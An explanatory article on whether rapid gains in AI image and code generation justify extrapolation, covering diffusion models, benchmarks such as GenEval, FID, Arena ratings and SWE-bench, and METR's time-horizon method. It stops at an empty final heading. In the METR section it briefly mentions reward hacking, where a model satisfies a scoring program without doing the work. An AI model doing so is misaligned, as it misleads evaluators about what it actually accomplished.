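# Will the rapid gains in image and code generation continue? What past jumps show about extrapolating

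## What image and code models are, and what the question is

An image model is a program that generates pictures from a written description. A code model is a language model (a program that continues text) that people use to write, change or run other programs. Both kinds have improved quickly since about 2021, but people who accept that record still disagree about whether it justifies expecting more of the same. Extrapolation means predicting values outside the observed range by continuing a pattern found inside it. Whether it is sound here depends a good deal on exactly what someone is predicting, and specifying that requires knowing how the models work and how people score them.

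In April 2022 OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, then one of the best image models. The company's research paper included a batch of attempts at a sign reading "deep learning", which looked like signs but had scrambled lettering. In November 2026 OpenAI released Images 2.6. According to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the model turns a product photograph into a looping animation and keeps a character or a brand's details constant through successive edits. One version is better than its predecessor at laying out posters, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), and posters need legible words. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) lists readable text, long a weakness of image tools, among the major gains of OpenAI's image generator.

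For code, the 2022 result is DeepMind's AlphaCode. In simulated programming contests, where each problem calls for one short self-contained program, it placed on average within the top 54% of human entrants, roughly the middle of the field. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and described an experiment with it. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, in Hindustan Times, relays the company's account. An engineer asked the model for a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed code. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has drivers for disk, keyboard and network, a login screen and an installer.

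Neither contrast measures how fast the models improved. OpenAI published the scrambled signs as an example of a weakness and the animations to promote its product. The operating system comes from a vendor's account of a single run, and there is no common scale for comparing it with a contest ranking.

Fable 5.2 and Images 2.6 belong to the generation of models current in early December 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November. Newer models do not always rank higher. On Arena, a website where people vote blind between models' outputs, OpenAI's older GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led the image ranking in the last full week of November. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese site IT之家, gives its score as 1,430 points and its successor's, at a medium setting, as 1,414. On the usual scale for such rankings,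 a 16-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes. Fable 5.2 led Arena's ranking for website and interface code by 2 points, statistically tied with Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5.

### How a request becomes a picture or a program

Many image models work by diffusion, the removal of noise step by step. To train one, developers take captioned pictures and spoil each with random noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

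Here a runs from 1, the clean picture, down to 0, pure noise. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, removes part of the estimated noise, and repeats, often for tens of steps. The written description guides every step. Many systems compute the estimate twice, with and without the description, and exaggerate the difference, which makes the picture follow the description more closely.

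Other image models predict a picture piece by piece. A separate network first learns a catalogue of visual fragments, so that any picture can be represented as a sequence of catalogue entries. The image model then predicts the entries in order, using the description and the entries before each one, and a decoder converts the finished sequence into pixels. Some recent products also plan the scene before drawing it. Developers who use Images 2.6 can set the amount of planning, and Mediasat notes that the higher settings suit pictures with many elements or constraints.

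A code model uses the piece-by-piece method on text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), selects one, appends it and repeats. This doesn't guarantee a working program, but a code model that runs as an agent can test and correct its work. Ordinary software runs the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the output, including error messages, to the text that the model continues. The model then makes a change and the software reruns the tests, until they pass or the budget runs out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes a mid-priced model of this kind that makes plans, uses browsers and terminals, and runs autonomously.

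The loop is a difference between the two fields. A failed test helps a code model find the error, but no program can judge whether a poster is ugly as reliably as a test can detect broken code.

### Training and testing

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

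Pre-training is usually the first stage, in which the model learns regularities from a very large body of data. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026) describes it as the foundation that developers build on with additional training, testing and adjustment. It is a large enough undertaking to be scheduled in advance. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027.

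Reinforcement learning normally comes later. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Code suits this method because it offers a verifiable reward, one that a program can check automatically, such as whether the code passes its tests. Developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to make reasoning models, which are language models that produce intermediate working before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) cautions that this category is not sharply defined, since heavier reinforcement learning, more computation when answering and visible intermediate working all arrived within the same few months of 2024.

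Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark for coding agents, Anthropic reports 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 69.9% for Fable 5.2. Two more gains of that size would bring the score to about 97%, and a third would be impossible because the maximum is 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum. It then no longer separates them, and its flat scores don't show whether the models are still improving.

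### One score from many benchmarks

Because of saturation, a test that usefully ranked the models of 2023 may be useless for those of 2026, and a test hard enough for 2026 would have given every 2023 model a score close to zero. The research group Epoch AI tries to solve this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines results from many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index) into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It relies on some models having taken more than one of the tests. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, A and C can be compared through B's results.

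The central formula gives the score to expect from a model on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores climb around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model at ECI 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. By the same formula, ARC-AGI saturates at higher capabilities, and another ten-point gain, from ECI 160 to 170, raises the expected score only from about 96% to about 99%.

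Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of results, without using release dates or training compute. It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary: Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150, and places everything else relative to those two. The scale has no maximum.

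A single number hides differences between skills and between tests. GPT-6 Astra led the index in the autumn of 2026 with 166, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks that into 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where the lower-ranked Fable 5.1 had 167. Epoch AI also concedes in *Epoch Capabilities Index* that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, so the index overrates some models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection, comparing the index to IQ. It argues that the size of each interval depends on modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gap need not represent the same difference in ability at every level of the scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, which a single axis of difficulty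 cannot represent. These objections weaken claims about how much better a model has become, or how it compares with a person, more than they weaken the observation that later models beat earlier ones on many tests at once.

The ECI rates language models. It excludes rankings based on votes because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Code therefore has a long common scale, with the weaknesses just described, but the index does not cover image generation.

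### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. A sigmoid, or S-curve, rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the example of total cases in an epidemic. Infections multiply while most people are still susceptible, and the total levels off as fewer people are left to infect. The table shows three invented quantities that start at 1 and roughly double in the first period. The S-curves are logistic curves, the usual textbook kind.

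| Period | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 100 | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 506 |

At period 3 the values differ by less than ordinary measurement error. By period 10 the largest is eleven times the smallest. A logistic curve stops steepening and starts to flatten at its inflection point, which is at half its ceiling. The lower S-curve reaches this point between periods 6 and 7, and the higher one only around period 10.

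The shape of a record also depends on its units. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so scores on any benchmark that models eventually master must flatten, even if the models keep improving. The ECI can rise in a straight line while the benchmarks it combines saturate one after another. A straight line on the ECI can also correspond to exponential growth in another measure, such as the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a ten-point gain means tasks four times as long.

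### Three claims in one question

"Will the rapid gains continue?" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that scores will keep rising. It would be true if just one future model beat today's best on a test, even if progress had slowed greatly.

A stronger claim is that scores will keep rising at the same rate. Testing it requires choosing a unit and a past period, because the rate has varied. In a study of acceleration, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, while the fourth, built from WeirdML, showed no change of pace. It also found that the trend among reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep as among other models. "The same rate" therefore depends on whether the trend line starts in 2023 or in late 2024.

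Another claim is that the rise will matter outside tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. The tasks and the standard came from a single organisation, but the result shows that a model can lead the index and still fall short at real work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, an admiring review, the blogger thezvi writes that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that its advantage lies in long or difficult tasks. A model can also become more useful in some ways without scoring higher. Images 2.6 ranks below its predecessor with Arena's voters, but it produces pictures 50% faster and can animate them.

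Enthusiasts conclude that the record of past progress is the best guide available and that progress will probably continue for years at about its present pace. They grant that every such curve flattens eventually, but they hold, as Astral Codex Ten argues, that anyone who expects it to flatten before a particular level should explain why.

Sceptics conclude that the record mostly shows models getting better at what developers can measure and train for, and that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. They may well expect higher scores next year, but they deny that the past rate of improvement can be used to predict when progress will slow or how much finished work the models will do.

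## Image generation: what improved and how it is measured

Image models have improved largely through new methods, each of which fixed a different weakness. The measures have changed too, because the older ones no longer distinguished good models from each other or no longer matched human judgments. Both kinds of change make past progress hard to extrapolate.

### From adversarial networks to planning

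Before 2021 the leading method was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two networks. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator misclassifies. GANs could make convincing faces but were hard to train. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) treats the training as a game whose solution is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither network can do better by changing alone, and explains that ordinary training may never reach one. As a remedy, it gives each network its own learning rate. GANs still tended to produce a narrow range of pictures, and they worked best on one kind of subject at a time.

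Diffusion removed the need for an opposing network. A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in a noisy picture, which is a fixed target, so developers could train it on hundreds of millions of varied pictures without the process breaking down. Three systems of 2022 combined diffusion with text in different ways. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Google's Imagen took its text encoder, the part that turns a description into numbers, from a large language model, and its developers found that enlarging the encoder helped more than enlarging the part that draws. Stable Diffusion worked on a compressed version of the picture, which cut the computation enough for it to run on a home graphics card, and its developers let anyone download it. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) reported that the Hugging Face website hosted more than 4,000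 related models and repositories.

These models drew well but followed descriptions poorly, partly because captions on the web are short and leave out most of what a picture contains. For DALL-E 3 (2023), OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions for the training pictures. An image model trained on long captions works best with long requests, so a language model expanded users' requests. Expansion can make pictures match requests much more often, even when the image model stays the same. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gave several image models the same simple requests in short and expanded form. For one of them, Flux.1-dev, people judged 73.1% of the pictures correct with the short form and 95.3% with the expanded form.

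In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, which handles pictures as well as text. Before that, ChatGPT wrote a prompt and passed it to DALL-E 3, which received only that prompt and not the rest of the conversation. With the change, GPT-4o generated the picture itself, so it could use earlier messages, an uploaded photograph and its general knowledge.

The latest image models plan an image before drawing it. OpenAI's Images 2.0 (2026) researches the prompt, plans the composition and reasons about where things go, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. It can also search the web and check its own output, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*. *DraCo* (2025) describes a research model that first makes a low-resolution draft to use as a preview. Outsiders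 can't easily tell how much each technique contributes. Google disclosed neither the architecture nor the training methods of Nano Banana Pro, its leading image model of late 2025, according to *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*.

### A distance with a floor

The adversarial-network paper of 2017 also introduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which *CADMA* (2026) calls the dominant benchmark in image generation. A researcher passes a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through Inception, an older network for classifying images, which turns each picture into a long list of numbers called features. The researcher then computes the averages of the features in each set (μ) and how the features vary together (Σ, the covariance matrix). With r for real and g for generated, the formula that *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) sets out is:

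FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

The first term measures how far apart the averages are. The second measures the difference in spread, where tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula simplifies to (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where σ is the standard deviation. Like this sum of squares, the full formula is never negative, and it equals zero when the two sets have the same averages and covariances.

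Suppose the real pictures have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on that one feature. A model with an average of 6 and the right standard deviation gets an FID of 1, and so does a model with the right average and a standard deviation of 1. The first model's typical picture is off, while the second model's pictures are too alike. *CADMA* criticizes FID in general because a better score does not show whether a model's pictures are more faithful, more varied or both.

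FID rankings can also differ from human ones. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared several early models and found that FID ranked CogView2 best, whereas human raters put Stable Diffusion first for fidelity and CogView2 third. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) tested whether such disagreement arises because FID rewards variety, which a person looking at one picture cannot see, and found that differences in diversity did not explain it. Replacing Inception with a newer network, DINOv2, brought the scores much closer to human judgement, so Inception's features seem to be the main cause.

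Small differences in FID are also unreliable. *TRIG* (2026) cites work showing that the way images are resized or compressed changes the score, and that the usual estimate of FID has a bias that varies from model to model. FID also doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt. A model could score well even if it answered requests for cats with photographs of buses, provided that its output as a whole resembled the reference set.

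The main difficulty in fitting a trend is that the score cannot fall below zero, so its decline has to flatten as it gets close. A fall from 20 to 10 and then to 5 is steady progress in percentage terms but a slowdown in points.

### What people prefer

Voting avoids the old classifier. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes the procedure at the testing service Artificial Analysis: software picks two models at random and gives both the same prompt, and a visitor chooses the picture that fits it better. The votes become Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If model A has rating Ra and model B has rating Rb, the expected share of votes for A is:

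P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ra − Rb)/400))

For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. The leader should therefore win about 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, of the votes. This percentage doesn't measure how much better its pictures are. If two models differ only in the warmth of their lighting, and 64% of voters prefer the warmer one, the gap is 100 points. A real advance in drawing hands could produce the same gap if most prompts contained no hands.

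The scale has no natural zero either, so the ratio of two scores doesn't measure relative quality. In the art category of its text-to-image ranking on 29 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed the best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, at 86% of the leader's score. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would raise that figure to 92% without changing any predicted vote. With the gap between their ratings, the open model should win about a quarter of its contests with the leader.

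OpenAI held the first three places in that category. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst had 1,422 points and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst had 1,418, a gap at which the higher-rated model would be expected to win 50.6% of votes between the two. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 was fourth with 1,376. Its predecessor, MAI-Image-2.6, had entered the overall ranking in second place in August, 79 points above the version before it, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 was eighth, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 ninth and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 thirteenth. Nano Banana Pro, a year old, had fallen to 23rd, and DALL-E 3 was 82nd of 88.

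A model's rating can change even when the model doesn't, because it also depends on the other models and on who votes. The top OpenAI entry had 1,264 points on 16 December 2025 in *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) from LMArena (the site's earlier name), and 1,243 on 9 January in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2026). Both entries were presumably GPT Image 1.5, which OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) lists as the leader in February with 1,248. The December rating was based on fewer than 9,000 votes, which may explain much of the drop. Still, the drop of about 20 points is larger than the gap between the top two models in November.

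Votes also combine several qualities into one number. Ghosh and colleagues note that human preference reflects an image's beauty, its realism and how well it matches the prompt. They designed GenEval to measure only the match to the prompt.

### Checking the picture against the prompt

GenEval consists of 553 short prompts of six types: one object, two objects, a given number of objects, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with a colour each. An object detector draws a box around each object in the picture. A program counts the boxes or compares their positions, and CLIP names the colours. The picture passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues checked the method against 6,000 human annotations and found 83% agreement, close to the 88% agreement between annotators. The best model they tested passed 61% of the time overall, but no model passed more than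 15% of the time on relative position.

Two years later, Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 new annotations to check whether the automatic verdicts were still accurate. They also built a harder test, GenEval 2, which has 800 prompts, each with three to ten elements (objects, attributes, counts and relations), and asked people to judge part of it. The table shows their results without prompt expansion, in order of model release.

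| Model | GenEval, automatic (%) | GenEval, people (%) | GenEval 2, people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 4.3 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 15.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 14.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 31.0 |

The detector and the human judges differ by about two points for the oldest model and by 17.7 for the newest. The error changes the ranking, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is worse than Bagel by the automatic score, while people found it better than every other model in the table. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector was trained on ordinary photographs, and its rules are crude. For example, it may fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the boxes it draws around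 them overlap too much. Such mistakes became more common as models began to produce less predictable pictures. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 pictures that GenEval had failed, and it passed 190 of them. GPT-5.5 is itself a model, but its results point in the same direction as the human judgments.

People judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct when the prompts were expanded, so the GenEval benchmark is saturated. This didn't show in its automatic scores, which levelled off near 80%, largely because of limits in the detector used for scoring rather than in the image models.

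GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a model that answers questions about pictures, one question for each element. Its scores match human judgments better than those of rival methods, but they may also become less accurate for newer image models. Kamath and colleagues tested three such question-answering models with an older scoring method. Each model's scores matched human judgments well for image models released before it, but less well for those released later. Asking about one element at a time reduced the problem, but they do not claim to have removed it. Some of the new test is already too easy. *CAST* (2026) found that the newer FLUX.2-dev scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on 150 of the 800 prompts before any additional training.

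GenEval 2 is so much harder partly because a model must get every element of a prompt right. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of individual elements right. If its errors were independent, it would get all three elements right in 60% of the simplest prompts and all ten in 18% of the longest. The leading models scored close to zero on the longest prompts, so errors seem to accumulate faster than independence would predict. Small gains on single elements can therefore produce large gains on whole prompts, which is one reason improvements come suddenly.

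A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Bagel beat Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by more than ten points on GenEval when people scored the images, but it is last of the 88 models in Arena's art ranking, five places below Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

### Davis's reruns

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has tested the same ability with fewer and stranger requests. This ability, compositionality, means getting the parts of a description and the relations between them right, and it was also the subject of a 2022 bet. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), Davis gave ChatGPT 17 prompts that he had also given it in November 2024. The prompts came from experiments on DALL-E 2 in the autumn of 2022. ChatGPT had three chances at each prompt, and Davis explained what was wrong after a wrong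 picture.

It failed 11 of the 17 in November 2024 and four in July 2025. In July, it drew a rabbit with four ears, a violin without a bridge and a white bicycle with green wheels at the first attempt, and it correctly labelled the part of a ladder that people stand on. A rabbit with human ears took two attempts. Davis adds that most of the remaining mistakes were much closer to the request than before.

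Most of the failed requests depend on how an object works, whereas a four-eared rabbit needs only an extra pair of ears. An aeroplane that was meant to have eagle's wings instead of its own had both. A coffee cup with many holes still held its coffee. Asked to colour a bicycle's pedals orange, ChatGPT never managed to show the second pedal, and a bicycle frame without wheels had an impossible chain. Davis then added a prompt for a bicycle from any angle with both pedals visible, and that failed too.

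Davis used ChatGPT-4o both times, but between the two runs OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 with GPT-4o's own image generation. The comparison therefore spans a change of method and is weak evidence for a steady rate of improvement. It is also small, with one judge, and he or others had picked the prompts to make earlier models fail, so the results were almost bound to improve. Even so, a drop from 11 failures to four in eight months, on requests that had been in print since 2022, is hard to attribute to luck.

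### Which abilities are near their ceiling

Realism is probably near its limit, at least for ordinary subjects, though the evidence isn't firm because realism has no agreed scale with a maximum. OpenAI's safety document, *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, warns that the model's "heightened realism" could make deepfakes more convincing. But *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) still advertised more natural lighting and richer textures, so the company evidently saw room for improvement.

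Image models are also close to rendering short text accurately. OpenAI claims about 99% accuracy for Images 2.0 in any script, though The Next Web treated that figure as unproven until someone outside the company tests it. Models do worse on longer or more constrained text. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) includes requests such as a printed page with twelve lines of verse, each ending in "-ation", and the best image model satisfied 41.5% of the paper's text prompts.

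The benchmark has 801 prompts covering nine abilities. Software marks the relevant objects in each picture, and a fixed program then counts or measures them. In a check, the verdicts matched those of human annotators on 95.3% of the questions. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the picture met every hard requirement.

| Ability | GPT-Image-1 (2025) | GPT-Image-2.5 (2026) | Nano Banana Pro (2025) |
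|---|---|---|---|
| Text under constraints | 11.4 | 30.4 | 41.5 |
| Quantity and precision | 2.7 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 1.3 | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| Physical consistency | 5.1 | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| Consistency across one image | 2.6 | 9.8 | 24.4 |
| All nine abilities | 5.2 | 14.9 | 23.9 |

Hu and colleagues chose prompts that current models find difficult, so the low scores don't measure how well the models handle everyday requests. The differences between rows are more informative. From GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5, spatial reasoning rose by 17 points and physical consistency by only 3. Counting and spatial relations were also among the weak points in GenEval 2, where Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly only 60%.

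Some of GPT-Image-2.5's failures come from poor planning. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. Its score on tasks that require working something out first, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131, rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, but its score on spatial reasoning fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a program to draw each picture, scored 40.5% overall, though its pictures scored lower for beauty.

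Consistent editing is harder to measure because most of the claims about it come from the company selling the model. In September 2026, OpenAI said Images 2.5 was better at changing only what the user asks for and more likely to keep earlier edits. Two months later, it promised further improvements in consistency with Images 2.6. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) still describes keeping a character or product the same through many revisions as a practical challenge.

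### Why "exponential" is hard to state for images

None of these measures provides a long series on one scale. FID scores go back to 2017, but FID ignores the prompt and does not match human judgments. GenEval's automatic scores drifted, and its human scores are near the maximum. GenOlympiad tests four successive OpenAI models on one scale, from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5, and their scores nearly tripled, from 5.2% to 6.0%, 10.2% and 14.9%. With partial credit, scores for the same images doubled, from 14.9% to 15.8%, 23.4% and 29.6%.

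The human judgements that Kamath and colleagues collected cover the longest period, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 in December 2022 to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in August 2025. On GenEval, the easier test, the share of wrong pictures fell from 57.5% to 6.9%, halving about every ten or eleven months. On GenEval 2, the harder test, the share of correct pictures grew from 2.5% to 31.0%, doubling about every nine months. Both rates are calculated from the two end points alone. The second cannot last, because two more doublings would pass 100%. For the same models, the pace in points per month was about the same before and after Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (October 2024) on GenEval, but roughly tripled on GenEval 2.

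Elo ratings have no maximum, so in principle they could keep rising at a steady rate indefinitely. The top score in Arena's overall ranking rose from 1,264 in mid-December 2025 to 1,430 in late November 2026. If the two ratings are comparable, which is doubtful because older scores have shifted, the newer model would win about 72% of votes against the older one. If the top score rose another 166 points next year, the new leader would beat the current one equally often, whether voters preferred its images for accurate details, such as correct bicycle chains, or for nicer lighting.

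## Code generation: from short functions to tasks of many hours

Progress in code models is easier to extrapolate than progress in image models because a program can check the code, and because METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, has tried to put the leading models since 2019 on one scale that has no maximum. This scale, the time horizon, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It became the usual basis for extrapolation partly because models kept getting close to the maximum score on benchmarks scored by percentage.

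### From HumanEval to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI published HumanEval in July 2021. It has 164 short Python exercises, each with the opening line of a function, a description of what it should do, and tests that the model doesn't see. Codex, the model OpenAI introduced with it, solved 28.8% of the exercises at the first attempt and about 70% with 100 attempts at each.

Because the number of attempts matters so much, researchers state it in the name of the score. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. To estimate it, a researcher generates n attempts, counts the c attempts that pass, and computes:

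pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A high pass@100 is useful only if the user can tell which of the 100 programs works.

By mid-2024 the best models solved more than 90% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Academic researchers had already released a harder test, SWE-bench, in October 2023. It consists of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must change the code so that it passes the project's tests. Claude 2, the best model at the time of the release, solved 1.96% of the problems, although Anthropic had reported three months earlier that it scored 71.2% on HumanEval.

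Scores from different benchmarks cannot be joined into one series. The drop from 71% to 2% reflects a change of test, and there is no fixed way to convert points on one benchmark into points on the other. Even a revised version of the same benchmark starts a new series. In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench researchers released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. The same model, GPT-4o, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

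The best scores on SWE-bench Verified passed 80% in November 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a programmer who wrote correct code but couldn't guess what the faulty tests required might score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores without improving their coding. Since the faulty tests lower scores and this exposure can raise them, a score can't be corrected by simply subtracting the two effects. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

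The best models took about three years to exceed 90% on HumanEval. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, although the first scores on it were only slightly higher than those on HumanEval. The shorter time suggests faster progress, but developers also optimise more deliberately for well-known benchmarks, and the broken tests in SWE-bench Verified helped make it stop being useful before models had solved everything in it. In September 2025 the data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, which has longer problems and some private code, and the best models initially scored below 25%.

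### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them in 79 families of related tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Most are about software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they range from writing a function to training a classifier. Each must be self-contained, so that a person or a model can do it without knowing the history of a project.

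METR then times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. People typically make about four attempts per task. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, METR paid people extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time for the task. If one person needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the human time is √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes, rather than the ordinary average of 75.

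The models work as agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work.

For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates success to human time:

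p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the expression in the brackets is zero and p is 50%. The fitting software finds the h and β that best match the recorded successes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family so that near-copies of one task don't dominate.

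If a model has an h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, a four-hour task is two doublings longer than its 50% horizon, so its chance of success is σ(0.6 × −2) = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings below the 50% horizon, and 60 / 2^2.31 is about 12 minutes. With a β of 0.4, the 80% horizon would be only about five minutes, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in the length of task they complete reliably.

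A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and individual tasks vary. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

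The human in the comparison also knows little about the project. METR suggests imagining a new hire or a freelance contractor, since someone who already knew the code would often be quicker. Most paid work is also messier and harder to score than the test tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at only 9 minutes on research tasks inside Google and 16 minutes on those inside OpenAI.

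### The series and its doubling times

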